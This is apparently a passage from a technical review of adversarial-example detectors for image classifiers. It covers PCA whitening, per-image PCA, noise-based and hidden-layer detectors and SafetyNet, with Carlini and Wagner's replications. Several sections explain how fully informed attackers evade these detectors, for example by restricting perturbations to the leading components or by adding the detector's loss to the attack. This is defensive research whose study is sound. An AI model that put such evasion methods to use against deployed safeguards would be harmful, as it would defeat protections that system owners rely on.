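If μ_v = 1 and σ_v = 0.2, the penalties total 3.2 at v = 1 and 5.5 at v = 1.19, and they grow without limit as v approaches 1.2. The attack is meant to keep v between 0.8 and 1.2 while it searches for a wrong label. With these penalties, it produced no adversarial MNIST digits and failed on 92% of the CIFAR-10 images. Hendrycks and Gimpel did not run the test on Tiny-ImageNet. They concluded that typical variances are hard for an attacker to achieve, but warned that future attacks might bypass the detector completely.

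### What the detector measured on MNIST

Carlini and Wagner first confirmed the MNIST result. For each component, they compared the average absolute coefficient over the training images with the average over adversarial examples, using the closest one the C&W attack could find for each test image. The averages differed only on the minor components, where the gap was large, so on MNIST the detector does catch an attacker who doesn't know about it.

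They traced the cause to the way MNIST was made. Its makers centred each digit in a larger frame, so the pixels around the border are nearly always black. The last 74 components consist almost entirely of these border pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set. Ordinary attacks brighten border pixels slightly, and whitening greatly enlarges that change by dividing it by a number close to zero.

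Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector uses the last 85 coefficients on MNIST, so most of its input comes from those 74 components. A rule that flags any digit with a grey border would probably work about as well. It would also be just as easy to evade, because an attacker can leave the border unchanged.

The artefact probably also explains why the evasion test failed on MNIST. Changing a border pixel by one brightness level moves v far outside the permitted range, where the logarithm is undefined, so a search that takes steps of that size can fail immediately even if adversarial examples with a normal variance exist.

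The test was also stricter than evasion requires, because it counted unusually low variances as failures even though the detector would accept them. If the clean variances follow a normal distribution, about a third of clean images would fail the same requirement. The 92% failure rate on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence of how well the detector resists a competent attacker.

### The disagreement over CIFAR-10

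When Carlini and Wagner repeated their comparison on CIFAR-10, they found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images and concluded that the defence works only on MNIST. Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported an AUROC of at least 92.8% on the same dataset.

Attack strength may account for much of the disagreement. A fast-gradient step of ten brightness levels on every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 distortion of about 2.2. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment with the same step size, Hendrycks and Gimpel's iterative attack had a mean distortion of 0.43. The C and W attack needed only 0.169 on the CIFAR-10 classifier that Carlini and Wagner used. The variance a perturbation adds grows with the square of its size, so if the perturbation patterns were similar, the C and W examples would add about a sixth as much variance as the iterative ones and less than 1/150 as much as the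 fast-gradient ones. These ratios are rough because the classifiers also differed.

Carlini and Wagner compared the average size of each coefficient across many images, whereas the detector combines 573 coefficients from a single image. If a perturbation raised the variance of every minor coefficient by 25%, the average size of each would rise by only 12%, which is easy to overlook. If the coefficients varied independently, their combined variance would normally fluctuate by about 6% from image to image, so a rise of 25% would stand out. It fluctuates more than this in real images, because a photograph of grass or gravel raises many minor coefficients at once.

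A defender can find out which explanation applies by running the detector on C and W examples and recording the detection and false-alarm rates. The answer matters only if the attacker doesn't know about the detector, because an attacker who does can avoid changing the minor components altogether.

### An attack that leaves the minor components alone

Carlini and Wagner did this by restricting the perturbation to the first k components:

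δ = U_k a

Here U_k contains the first k columns of U, and the attack searches for the k numbers in a instead of individual pixel changes. The components are orthogonal, so this perturbation doesn't change any later coefficient. The detector's score therefore stays the same, and the detector missed these examples.

The restriction may force the attacker to distort the image more. Suppose there are four components, and the target's score rises by 3, 1, −2 and 6 for each unit of movement along them. An unrestricted attacker can raise the score by √(9 + 1 + 4 + 36) = 7.1 per unit of distortion. An attacker who uses only the first two components can raise it by √(9 + 1) = 3.2, and so needs 2.2 times the distortion for the same gain. On CIFAR-10, however, the detector checks only 573 of the 3,072 components, so the attacker can still use the other 2,499.

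An evaluator who runs this attack should recompute the score on the final image, because clipping pixels to the range from black to white, or rounding them to whole brightness levels, puts a little of the perturbation back into the minor components.

### Deleting the minor components

A defender can also stop the classifier from using the minor components. In *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) project the training images onto the first k components, train a classifier on the k coefficients, and project every new input the same way. Keeping 99% of the variance in MNIST takes 331 of the 784 components.

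Bhagoji and colleagues reason from a linear classifier, which multiplies each component by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose clean images have a standard deviation of 2 along component A and 0.1 along component B, and the two are equally useful for telling the classes apart. For both to have the same influence, A needs a weight of 0.5 and B a weight of 10. An attacker who wants to change the score by 1 must move the image by 2 along A, but only by 0.1 along B. Removing B loses some information but forces the attacker to move the image twenty times as far. In a linear classifier trained on MNIST, they found that many of the components with the least variance had large weights. The first component was an exception, with the largest weight, because it separates the classes best.

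A neural network could learn to ignore the minor components without help, since its first layer can apply any linear transformation. But Bhagoji and colleagues point out that ordinary training rewards accuracy and not robustness, so it does not push the network to do this.

A softer version, "anti-whitening", multiplies each coefficient by a power of its standard deviation instead of dividing by it. With a power of one, component A's standard deviation rises from 2 to 4 and component B's falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The classifier can still use B, but only with a weight of about 100, and training methods that penalise large weights discourage this.

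Against a fully informed attacker, Bhagoji and colleagues report that the defence increased the distortion needed by up to five times, and usually lowered accuracy on clean data by 0.5 to 2 percentage points. The attack was a fair one in an important respect. The projection is a fixed matrix B placed before the classifier, so its gradient is exact:

gradient at the input = Bᵀ · (gradient at the projected input)

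The defence therefore does not mask gradients. It aims only to move the decision boundary further from clean images.

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt Bhagoji and colleagues' defense on MNIST with 26 networks that kept between 9 and 784 principal components. All the networks that kept more than 25 components reached at least 97% accuracy. The hardest network to attack kept exactly 25, and fooling it took nearly three times as much distortion as fooling the network that kept all 784. This supports, to a limited extent, Bhagoji and colleagues' claim that keeping fewer components can make a network harder to attack.

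The networks in this comparison were fully connected, meaning that every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. A convolutional network looks for local patterns, so it cannot directly use PCA coefficients, which have no positions in the image. But an ordinary convolutional network with no defence was more accurate, at 99.5%, and harder to attack than the best PCA network.

Carlini and Wagner then removed the difference in architecture. They projected each image onto the leading components, converted the result back into pixels, and trained a convolutional network on the rebuilt images. This network reached 99% accuracy with 25 or more components, but it was no harder to attack than one trained on the original images.

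Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, revived the idea with sparse PCA, in which each component uses only a few pixels. They kept about 5% of the weights in each MNIST component, or roughly 39 of 784 pixels. A component of length one spread evenly over all 784 pixels has a weight of 1/28 on each, so an attacker who changes every pixel by 0.1 can shift the component's coefficient by 784 × 0.1/28 = 2.8. If the component is spread evenly over 39 pixels instead, the same attacker can shift the coefficient by only 0.62.

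For a linear classifier on top of the components, this gives a guarantee. Let W hold the components, u the classifier's weights, and m the amount by which an image's score exceeds the decision boundary. The label cannot change if every pixel changes by less than

m / ‖Wᵀu‖₁

The denominator sums the absolute influence of each pixel on the score. Sparse components tend to make it smaller, which increases the safe distance as long as m does not shrink too. The argument is weaker for L2 perturbations, because each component has length one whether or not it is sparse.

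The experiments used a small network with two hidden layers, which the guarantee does not cover. With 100 to 200 components on MNIST and a fast-gradient step of 0.1, accuracy stayed above 95% with sparse PCA and fell below 80% with ordinary PCA. At a step of 0.2, it was about 70% with sparse PCA and close to chance with ordinary PCA. Sparse PCA also did better against PGD, and at telling aeroplanes from frogs in greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Its advantage was slight against an attack that used only the classifier's outputs.

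Steunou and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the projection, so their results are more informative than a test against an attacker unaware of the defense. But they compare sparse PCA only with ordinary PCA. Defenders need a comparison with an undefended convolutional network, a test that the earlier PCA filter failed.

### Whether attacks need the minor components

Whitening can make a perturbation look concentrated in the minor components when it is not. If the fast gradient sign method changes each pixel by 10/255 = 0.039 and the signs of the changes are random, the perturbation has a typical coefficient of 0.039 along every component. Whitening divides this coefficient by the component's standard deviation on clean images, which gives 0.02 for a standard deviation of 2 and 39 for a standard deviation of 0.001. So the detector's success against this attack does not show that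 adversarial perturbations concentrate in the minor components. Random pixel noise of the same strength would also be flagged, and images from a noisy camera may be too.

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) gives a reason for attackers to favour directions of low variance. Suppose every clean image has a second pixel of exactly zero. Classifiers with weights (1, 0) and (1, 10) then give every clean image the same score, so they have the same accuracy on clean images. For the image (1, 0), the first classifier's boundary is a distance of 1 away. The second classifier's boundary is tilted towards the unused pixel and is only 1/√101, or about 0.1, away.

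Tanay and Griffin show that a tilted boundary of this kind always exists if the data have directions of low variance. It performs as well or almost as well as the original on clean data, and its adversarial examples can be arbitrarily strong. In this explanation the minor components carry no useful information and the tilt is an accident of training, whereas in Bhagoji and colleagues' explanation they carry useful information that the classifier needs large weights to use. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) reports that Tanay and Griffin suspected overfitting as a cause.

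The argument proves that tilting can produce adversarial examples, but not that trained networks are tilted. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that ordinary networks are tilted and that adversarial training removes the tilt. Its experiments are consistent with this but don't prove it. Adversarial examples made for adversarially trained networks lay closer to the region that clean images occupy than those made for ordinary networks.

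*Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) uses a network whose effective weights can be read off directly, and measures how closely they align with the leading principal components of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Networks with ordinary training aligned with the leading components more than adversarially trained ones did, which is the opposite of what one would expect if adversarial training mainly turned weights away from the minor components. However, the measure is a dot product, so a network with larger weights scores higher even if its weights point in the same directions.

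Carlini and Wagner's convolutional network is better evidence on whether attackers need the minor components, because its input contained only the leading ones. Fooling it took no more distortion than fooling an ordinary network, so attackers can do without the minor components, at least on MNIST.

Much the same holds for fine and coarse patterns. In photographs, minor components are mostly fine patterns, also called high frequencies because brightness alternates rapidly across the image. Steunou and colleagues describe their L-infinity perturbations as high-frequency noise over the whole image, but they base this on looking at examples, not on measuring frequencies. The 3×3 mean filter is a more direct test. It removes most fine patterns, yet an attacker who knew about the filter needed no extra distortion to succeed, so an attack can work with coarse patterns.

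### PCA within a single image

A later detector, described in *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples* (Jere, Herbig and colleagues, 2020), avoids the huge covariance matrix by applying PCA to each image on its own. It treats the rows of a 224 by 224 photograph as 224 data points, each with 672 values, and finds the patterns that the rows share. This produces at most 224 components.

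The detector rebuilds the image from its principal components and classifies the result. It removes the components one at a time, starting with the most minor, until the label changes. It then records a point (k, p), where k is the number of components left when the label changes and p is the classifier's probability at that stage. For example, a clean photograph might keep the label "shark" down to 20 components, while an adversarial one might lose its false label at 170. A simple classifier trained on many such points can separate the two kinds of image.

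Jere and colleagues tested their detector against DeepFool, JSMA and the C&W attack on three ImageNet classifiers. They used 100 adversarial images for each of the nine combinations of attack and classifier, and 128 clean images. The detector's average accuracy was 94.81% when they trained and tested it on the same combination and 93.36% when they tested it on the others, so it did not depend much on a particular attack or classifier. The attacker knew the classifier but did not try to evade the detector.

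Gupte, Banburski and Poggio (2022), in *PCA as a defense against some adversaries*, repeated the experiment with more attacks and called the original results "highly optimistic". They also tried to recover the correct label by returning the first new label that appears as components are removed. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 classifier. Guessing would give a detection accuracy of 50%.

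| Attack | Strength setting | Detection accuracy | Correct label recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and W | – | 99.0% | 100% |
| DeepFool | 0.01 | 83.5% | 46.8% |
| DeepFool | 0.1 | 84.5% | 41.9% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 79.5% | 55.5% |
| PGD | 0.05 | 58.5% | 37.6% |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.03 | 69.5% | 28.1% |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.1 | 64.0% | 11.1% |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.5 | 81.0% | 1.6% |

These figures come from a simple linear detector. A small neural network did better on the harder cases, raising accuracy on the stronger PGD attack from 58.5% to 77.0%. The test set had only 100 images, and for most attacks the linear detector did better on test images than on training images, so differences of a few points mean little.

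Gupte and colleagues attribute the excellent C and W result to the attack's usual low-confidence form, which tends to leave the correct class with the second-highest logit, so that a small disturbance restores it. Returning the second-highest class without any PCA recovered 96.4% of the labels. The detector therefore seems to recognise low-confidence examples more than adversarial ones, and raising the attack's confidence parameter κ would test this. PCA does help with other attacks, since the second-highest class was correct for only 10% of the weaker PGD images.

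Gupte and colleagues suspect that an attacker who knows about the defence can bypass it. The attacker could rebuild the image with several numbers of components and search for a perturbation that gives the target label every time. The false label would then stay the same as components are removed, as the label of a clean image does.

### Adding noise to the minor components

*Efficient detection of adversarial images* (Yadav, Mundra and colleagues, 2020) uses principal components computed from a whole dataset. Its detector, PERT, converts a CIFAR-10 image to 3,072 coefficients, adds Gaussian noise to the last 1,000, converts the result back to pixels and classifies it. PERT repeats this with fresh noise and flags the image if any noisy copy gets a different label from the original. The table shows the share of images PERT flagged.

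| Maximum copies | Clean | Fast gradient sign | L-BFGS | PGD | C and W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2% | 50.0% | 89.2% | 55.0% | 96.5% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 63.5% | 92.5% | 65.1% | 98.2% |
| 25 | 1.9% | 75.3% | 95.0% | 75.1% | 100% |

Elsewhere in the paper, the same setting with ten copies detected 69.4% of fast-gradient images instead of 63.5%, so the results vary noticeably between runs.

Yadav and colleagues chose the minor components because they assumed that adversarial perturbations lie mainly there. The results do not test that assumption, because noise in the minor components changes a label if the image is close to a decision boundary, whatever the direction of the perturbation. The detector does best against L-BFGS and the C and W attack, whose examples usually lie just over the boundary. High-confidence examples would be harder to detect, and an attacker who knew about the detector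 could average gradients over many draws of the noise. Yadav and colleagues note that attacks have beaten earlier PCA defences and say that theirs does well against such an attack, but the attacks in their tests do not adapt to the detector.

Clean images account for most of the computation because the detector has to check all 25 noisy copies of each one before accepting it. A second version, APERT, can stop early. It measures how much the class probabilities change with each noisy copy, combines the changes into a running score, and stops when the score crosses an upper threshold for "adversarial" or a lower one for "clean". With equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, APERT needed about two copies per image on average, down from between 13 and 16. The time per image fell from more than four seconds to 0.6–0.7 seconds, with similar detection rates at a false-alarm rate of around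 5%.

### PCA on a network's features

Other defences apply PCA to values that a network has computed, instead of to pixels. Li and Li did this with hidden layers in 2016. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (Lo, Oza and Patel, 2021) studies networks that learn a single class, such as the digit 8, and flag anything they reproduce badly. It argues that removing components suits this task better than ordinary classification, because a network that only has to describe one class can discard much more detail than one that must tell ten classes apart. The defence keeps only the leading components of the network's compressed description of its input. This projection has a usable gradient, so it does not mask gradients. The paper reports better robustness with seven such networks on five datasets, but the full defence also uses adversarial training, so PCA accounts for only part of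 the improvement.

*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) builds a detector on CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions, and uses PCA to combine CLIP's features into a more compact form. Averaged over attacks, PCA separated clean from adversarial images better than taking the minimum, maximum or mean of the features. The detector had the best average results of the methods compared for every classifier except ConvNeXt-Tiny, where it came second. The choice of PCA relied on a validation set that included adversarial images, so a defender facing a very different attack should recheck that choice.

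## Detectors trained on hidden layers

A defender who can generate adversarial examples can train a second model to classify inputs as clean or adversarial. That model can take as input either the image's pixels or the activations that the original classifier computes from them. Activations look more promising because a perturbation too faint to see can grow from layer to layer, as Liao and colleagues found with their pixel-trained denoiser.

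### Detectors that take pixels as input

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), Grosse and colleagues first used a statistical test to check whether a batch of inputs came from the same distribution as the training data. A batch of 50 adversarial inputs was enough to reveal most of the attacks they tried, although JSMA on a neural network needed 100. The test cannot identify which inputs in a batch are adversarial, and its success depends on the attack. Carlini and Wagner repeated it with examples from their C and W attack and found no significant difference with 100 images, or with 10,000 on CIFAR-10.

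To judge single inputs, Grosse and colleagues used a classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. In their own tests, it detected more than 80% of adversarial inputs. When the attacker built the examples on a close copy of the network, it detected 60% in the worst case. Gong and colleagues left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate network on clean images and their adversarial copies. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on MNIST, this network detected C and W examples from an attacker unaware of the detector with 98% accuracy. Both detectors also caught targeted examples after training only on untargeted ones.

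The fully informed attacks that beat both detectors on MNIST also worked on CIFAR-10, where they needed less than 5% more distortion than without a detector. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) adds that Grosse and colleagues tested the extra class only on small models with few classes, and that the defender needs examples of an attack before training, which is also true of detectors trained on activations.

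### A small network attached to the classifier

Metzen and colleagues build their detector in four steps:

1. Train the classifier on clean images as usual, then freeze its weights.
2. Run one chosen attack on every training image. This gives one adversarial copy of each and doubles the dataset.
3. Attach a small convolutional network to the output of one hidden layer. It produces a number p between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the input is adversarial.
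4. Train only the small network, minimising −log(p) on adversarial copies and −log(1 − p) on clean images.

Because the classifier's weights stay fixed, its accuracy on clean images does not change. For CIFAR-10, this was a 32-layer network with 91.3% accuracy.

The best layer for attaching the detector depended on the attack. For the fast gradient sign method and its iterative version, it was a middle layer, where the features are already fairly abstract but the network has not yet reduced the image's resolution. For DeepFool, the deepest attachment point worked best.

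Metzen and colleagues measured detection accuracy on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, so guessing would give 50%. On CIFAR-10, detection accuracy was above 80% for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for every attack that cut it below 10%. The L-infinity attacks changed pixels by at most four brightness levels, which people cannot see.

They also tested photographs from ten ImageNet classes, with the detector attached to VGG16, a widely used classifier. Accuracy was at least 85% in every setting but one. The detector stayed at chance on an iterative attack with an L2 limit of 400 brightness levels, a typical change of about one level per value on a 224 by 224 colour image. A detector trained on the same attack with a limit of 1,200 reached 78% accuracy on the images with a limit of 400, so the weaker perturbations left a detectable trace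 that the first detector had not learned to find. A defender whose detector stays at chance should try training on larger perturbations before concluding that the attack is undetectable.

Metzen and colleagues suggest that detection works because these attacks tend to produce similar perturbations each time, even though many different ones may fool the classifier on a given image. If so, an attacker who chose at random among the perturbations that fool the classifier would be harder to detect.

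### An attacker who uses the detector's gradient

Metzen and colleagues also built a fully informed attacker. It repeats this step, clipping the result to stay within ε of the original image:

x ← x + α · [(1 − σ) · sign(∇J_cls) + σ · sign(∇J_det)]

J_cls is the classifier's loss on the correct label, and J_det is the detector's loss on the label "adversarial", so raising J_det makes the image look clean to the detector. The weight σ sets how much the detector counts. In the test, α was 0.25 brightness levels and ε was one level.

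When σ = 0.3, each step brightens a pixel by 0.25 levels if brightening it raises both losses, but by only 0.25 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.1 levels if brightening it raises the classifier's loss and lowers the detector's. The attack therefore works fastest on pixels where the same change raises both losses. With σ at 0.3 or 0.4, it cut the classifier's accuracy below 30% and brought the detector close to chance.

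In response, they trained the detector against this attacker. Each time an image came up in training, they attacked it with probability one half, using a random σ between 0 and 1 and the detector's current weights, so the attack changed as the detector improved. The new detector's accuracy stayed above 70% for every σ, counting only adversarial examples that fooled the classifier. This is a real improvement on the first detector, but the test used the same attacker as training, and that attacker could change each pixel by only one level.

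Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the original version, without this retraining. It caught 99% of examples from the fast gradient sign method and JSMA. They had difficulty training it to detect C and W examples, and tried different optimisers and settings. Their best detector flagged 81% of C and W examples from an attacker unaware of the detector, but also 28% of clean images. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy would be 76.5%, well below the figures of over 90% for attacks that fooled the classifier almost as often.

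A fully informed attacker, who combined the classifier and detector into the function G, evaded the detector completely. The mean L2 distortion rose by a third, from 0.169 to 0.227, but on CIFAR-10 this raises the typical change only from 0.8 to 1.0 brightness levels. Keeping the detector's weights secret also gave little protection. In a transfer test on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner attacked one detector and tested the resulting examples on another trained on different data. Low-confidence examples evaded the second detector 84% of the time, and high-confidence ones did so 98% of the time with 28% more distortion.

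These tests do not establish how well the retrained detector would perform against the C and W attack. Its 70% figure was measured against its designers' own attacker.

### A cascade of simple classifiers

Li and Li wanted a detector simpler than a second neural network. They first applied PCA to the activations of VGG-16's first fully connected layer, using 50,000 ImageNet photographs and 4,000 adversarial examples generated with L-BFGS. The adversarial examples varied less than clean images on the leading components but more on the last 1,000 to 1,500, where some lay five or ten standard deviations from the average.

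A detector trained on those minor components separated normal from adversarial images with more than 99% accuracy. Li and Li dropped it because the minor components contribute almost nothing to the image classifier's decision, so an attacker who knew of the detector could remove the trace and still get the wrong label. Carlini and Wagner later evaded the detector that applies PCA to pixels for much the same reason.

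Li and Li also noticed that L-BFGS examples have unusually low logits. Clean images had on average about one class with a logit above 20, while only 1% of adversarial examples had any. Softmax confidence doesn't show this because it depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 22 and 17 give a confidence of 99.3%, while the much lower logits of 12 and 5 give 99.9%.

The final detector uses statistics of the convolutional filters' outputs. Each filter produces one value for each position in the image, so a single input gives a distribution of values per filter. The detector records the minimum, the maximum, and the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each distribution. If a filter gives 0, 1, 2, 4 and 9 at five positions, the minimum is 0, the maximum is 9, and the percentiles are 1, 2 and 4.

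The detector also converts the values of all K filters at each position into K whitened PCA coefficients. It then averages the absolute value of each coefficient over all positions. A layer with 64 filters therefore gives 6 × 64 = 384 features.

Each layer has its own linear support vector machine (SVM), which computes a weighted sum of the features and compares it with a threshold. The SVMs form a cascade, and the detector accepts an image as soon as one of them classifies it as clean. Otherwise the image goes on to the next layer's SVM, which also uses the features from the earlier layers. The detector flags an image only if every SVM does. Accepting many clean images early saves computation.

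Over 20 trials, the cascade averaged 83.4% accuracy and 90.7% AUROC on AlexNet, and 90.7% accuracy on VGG-16. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random adversarial image above a random clean one, so chance is 50%. The test set had 5,000 clean images and 2,000 L-BFGS examples, so if accuracy was measured on the whole set, a detector that labeled every image clean would be 71% accurate.

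### The failed replication, and what its rates mean

Carlini and Wagner trained and tested the cascade on C and W examples from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Unlike Li and Li, they describe the cascade as rejecting an image if any stage flags it. The table shows how much this difference matters, assuming three stages that each flag 80% of adversarial images and 40% of clean ones, and that make their errors independently.

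| Rule | Overall detection rate | Overall false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if every stage flags | 0.8³ = 51% | 0.4³ = 6% |
| Flag if any stage flags | 1 − 0.2³ = 99% | 1 − 0.6³ = 78% |

In Li and Li's cascade, one wrong "clean" verdict lets an adversarial image through, so they have to set each stage's threshold to send nearly all adversarial images on to the next stage (97% on AlexNet and 98% on VGG-16). If an image is instead rejected when any stage flags it, false alarms accumulate. Carlini and Wagner report false-alarm rates of 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10 for the whole cascade, but these rates follow from the any-stage rule and do not describe the cascade that Li and Li built.

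The first stage alone performed poorly, and its rates hold under either rule. It flagged 62% of adversarial images and 37% of clean ones on MNIST, and 56% and 40% on CIFAR-10. This is good evidence that the first layer's statistics are of little use for detecting C and W examples on small images. It is weaker evidence about the full cascade on ImageNet, where Li and Li found that later AlexNet layers separated the images better than early ones.

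The word "positive" causes a similar confusion. Li and Li use it for adversarial images in their main text, but their supplement labels clean images 1. They say that the first VGG layer could identify more than 80% of clean images without passing any adversarial ones. Carlini and Wagner restate this as a true-positive rate of 80% with no false positives, which is right only if "positive" means clean. A reader who takes it to mean adversarial would wrongly conclude that the first stage caught 80% of adversarial images without a false alarm.

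### Whether the features stop a gradient attack

Li and Li claim that their features essentially prevent gradient attacks because they are "non-subdifferentiable". They expected attackers to need a gradient-free search. The best such method they tried could handle several hundred variables, while a 224 by 224 colour image has about 150,000.

The claim is doubtful. In the example with outputs of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 9, raising the 9 by 0.1 raises the maximum by 0.1, so the maximum has a gradient of 1 for that output and 0 for the others. The gradient is undefined only when two values tie for the maximum. Percentiles behave similarly. Many image classifiers contain max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small window, and gradient descent trains them without difficulty. The SVM's weighted sum also has a simple gradient.

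The pass-or-continue decisions have no useful gradient, but an attacker can ignore them and lower one SVM's score directly. Li and Li's rule accepts an image if any stage classifies it as clean, so the attacker can target the weakest stage. Li and Li did not test this attack, and Carlini and Wagner tested the detector only against an attacker unaware of it.

### SafetyNet and its on-off codes

*SafetyNet* (Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, 2017) describes a detector that is deliberately hard to differentiate. The detector replaces each ReLU activation in a late layer with 1 if it exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.5, activations of 0.9, 0, 2.1 and 0.2 become the code 1, 0, 1, 0. Raising the last activation from 0.2 to 0.4 does not change the code, so an attacker gets no gradient from it. Another version uses four levels instead of two.

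An SVM then compares the code c with stored codes c_i from clean and adversarial training images:

f(c) = Σ α_i · y_i · exp(−‖c − c_i‖² / 2σ²) + b

Here y_i is +1 or −1 depending on the kind of image, α_i is a learned weight, b is a constant, and σ now sets how fast a stored code's influence fades with distance. With σ = 0.5, a stored code that differs in one position has an influence of exp(−2) = 0.14, and one that differs in four positions has an influence of exp(−8) = 0.0003, so the score is almost constant far from every stored code.

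When the defender trained and tested on the same attack, SafetyNet did about as well on CIFAR-10 as Metzen and colleagues' network. Examples that the classifier mislabeled with high confidence were easier to detect because their activations were more abnormal, while low-confidence examples, such as DeepFool's, were harder. Blurring and added noise, by contrast, are weaker against high-confidence examples.

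Lu and colleagues therefore added a rule that rejects images with low confidence. It divides the second-highest class probability by the highest, and on CIFAR-10 it rejects the image if the ratio exceeds 0.25. If the classifier gives "dog" 60% and "cat" 15%, the image is exactly at the limit. They then attacked the classifier and detector together, and compared the four-level SafetyNet with an attached network like Metzen and colleagues'. The table shows how many of the resulting images the confidence rule rejected.

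| Attack on classifier and detector | SafetyNet | Attached network |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| L0 | 43.6% | 4.0% |
| L2 | 54.0% | 5.5% |
| Fast gradient sign | 45.5% | 37.7% |
| DeepFool | 63.2% | 63.2% |

The L0 and L2 attacks could evade the attached network and still produce a confident wrong label. Against SafetyNet, they could usually produce only a less confident one, and the rule then caught about half of the results.

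Lu and colleagues also used the detector in a system that checks whether a photograph and its depth map show a real scene. With no attack, 9.7% of fake scenes passed as real. An attacker who could alter only the depth map raised this to 16.3% by targeting both the classifier and the detector.

All these attacks used gradient descent, which is a weak test of a detector designed to have no useful gradient. Lu and colleagues call the design gradient obfuscation and regard it as an advantage. But an attacker could get past the threshold with backward-pass approximation. An attacker could also match the late-layer activations of a clean image from another class, as Tramèr and colleagues did with other detectors. If the match is close, SafetyNet will accept the resulting code, and the attacker never needs the SVM's gradient. The confidence rule adds little difficulty, because its ratio can be included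 directly in the attack's loss.

### Attacks missing from the training data

A deployed detector will face attacks it was not trained on. Metzen and colleagues measured how well detectors handle such attacks by training on one attack and testing on the others. The table gives detection accuracy on the ten ImageNet classes.

| Trained on | Fast gradient sign | Iterative, L-infinity | Iterative, L2 | DeepFool, L2 | DeepFool, L-infinity |
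|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 89% | 84% | 66% | 61% | 80% |
| Iterative, L-infinity | 88% | 87% | 74% | 66% | 83% |
| Iterative, L2 | 63% | 61% | 90% | 78% | 69% |
| DeepFool, L2 | 84% | 81% | 88% | 85% | 83% |
| DeepFool, L-infinity | 89% | 89% | 87% | 81% | 91% |

Detectors trained on DeepFool, the strongest attack, reached at least 81% accuracy against every attack tested. Those trained on the weakest, the fast gradient sign method, reached only 61% against the L2 version of DeepFool. Similarly, detectors trained on small perturbations worked on larger ones from the same attack, but those trained on large perturbations did badly on small ones.

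The rule that detectors transfer from stronger to weaker attacks has exceptions. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on the iterative attack recognised the fast gradient sign method, while one trained on the fast gradient sign method failed on the iterative attack, both as the rule implies. But detectors trained on DeepFool did not work well against other attacks on the same dataset. The norm also matters. The detector trained on the iterative L2 attack got only 61% on the L-infinity version in the table. A defender should therefore train on strong attacks with small perturbations, but test on attacks left out of training.

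Lu and colleagues found that SafetyNet, trained on one L-infinity attack, kept more of its accuracy on other attacks than the attached network did. They think that reducing activations to a few levels removes subtle features that would otherwise interfere with detection. Li and Li report that their cascade was 97.3% accurate on a kind of image it had never trained on, patterns produced by an evolutionary algorithm that a classifier labels confidently but people cannot recognise. These patterns look so unlike photographs that the result is little evidence of how well the cascade detects faint perturbations.

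With detectors at several layers, there is no need to choose a single layer, but someone still has to choose which attack to train them on. *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (Sivamani, Sahay and El Gamal, 2020) attaches four networks at different depths of a classifier and flags an image if at least two of the networks flag it. The table shows detection rates on CIFAR-10, where this method flagged at most 0.06% of clean images.

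| Attack | Shallowest detector | Deepest detector | Vote of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 89.0% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| PGD | 69.5% | 82.4% | 85.4% |
| C and W | 65.5% | 80.1% | 85.0% |
| DeepFool | 72.1% | 87.9% | 94.2% |

Sivamani and colleagues trained the detectors separately for each attack and left unseen attacks to future work. Their "semi-white box" attacker knew the classifier but not the defence. The fast gradient sign method and PGD could change each pixel by 0.2, or 51 brightness levels, which is easily visible on a photograph, so the C&W and DeepFool rows are more useful. An attacker who knew about the defence would have to stop three of the four detectors from flagging the image, and could do so by adding the detectors' scores to the attack's loss.

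### Training a detector against its own attacker

Newer work also uses Metzen and colleagues' idea of attacking the detector during training. The detector that Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested with AutoAttack and PGD is a second classifier, which they call a verifier. It starts as a copy of the original classifier and learns to correctly label images that fool the original. Its score for an image is one minus the probability it gives to the original classifier's label. If the original classifier labels an image "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.8.

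The hidden layers matter only during training. For each class, Vashagh and Razavi-Far select up to 256 activations from late layers that best separate real members of the class from adversarial examples aimed at it. They record the median and spread of each on clean images and call the result the class's signature. The attack that supplies the training examples then minimises three terms together:

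classifier's loss on the target − verifier's loss on the correct label + 0.05 · G(x)

Here G(x) is small when the activations resemble the target class's signature (this G is unrelated to the function G that joins a classifier and detector). The verifier therefore trains on images that fool both the classifier and the verifier while producing normal-looking activations.

The signatures made detection worse, though they helped the verifier label clean images more accurately. Against a fully informed PGD attacker on CIFAR-10, adding them lowered AUROC from 83.2% to 79.1% and raised the share of adversarial examples that evaded the verifier from 51% to 57%. Training against an informed attacker mattered far more. In a separate comparison, removing that training cut AUROC from 81.7% to 1.0% and raised evasion from 54% to 99.8%. An AUROC near zero means that the attacker made nearly every adversarial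 image score as more normal than the clean ones.

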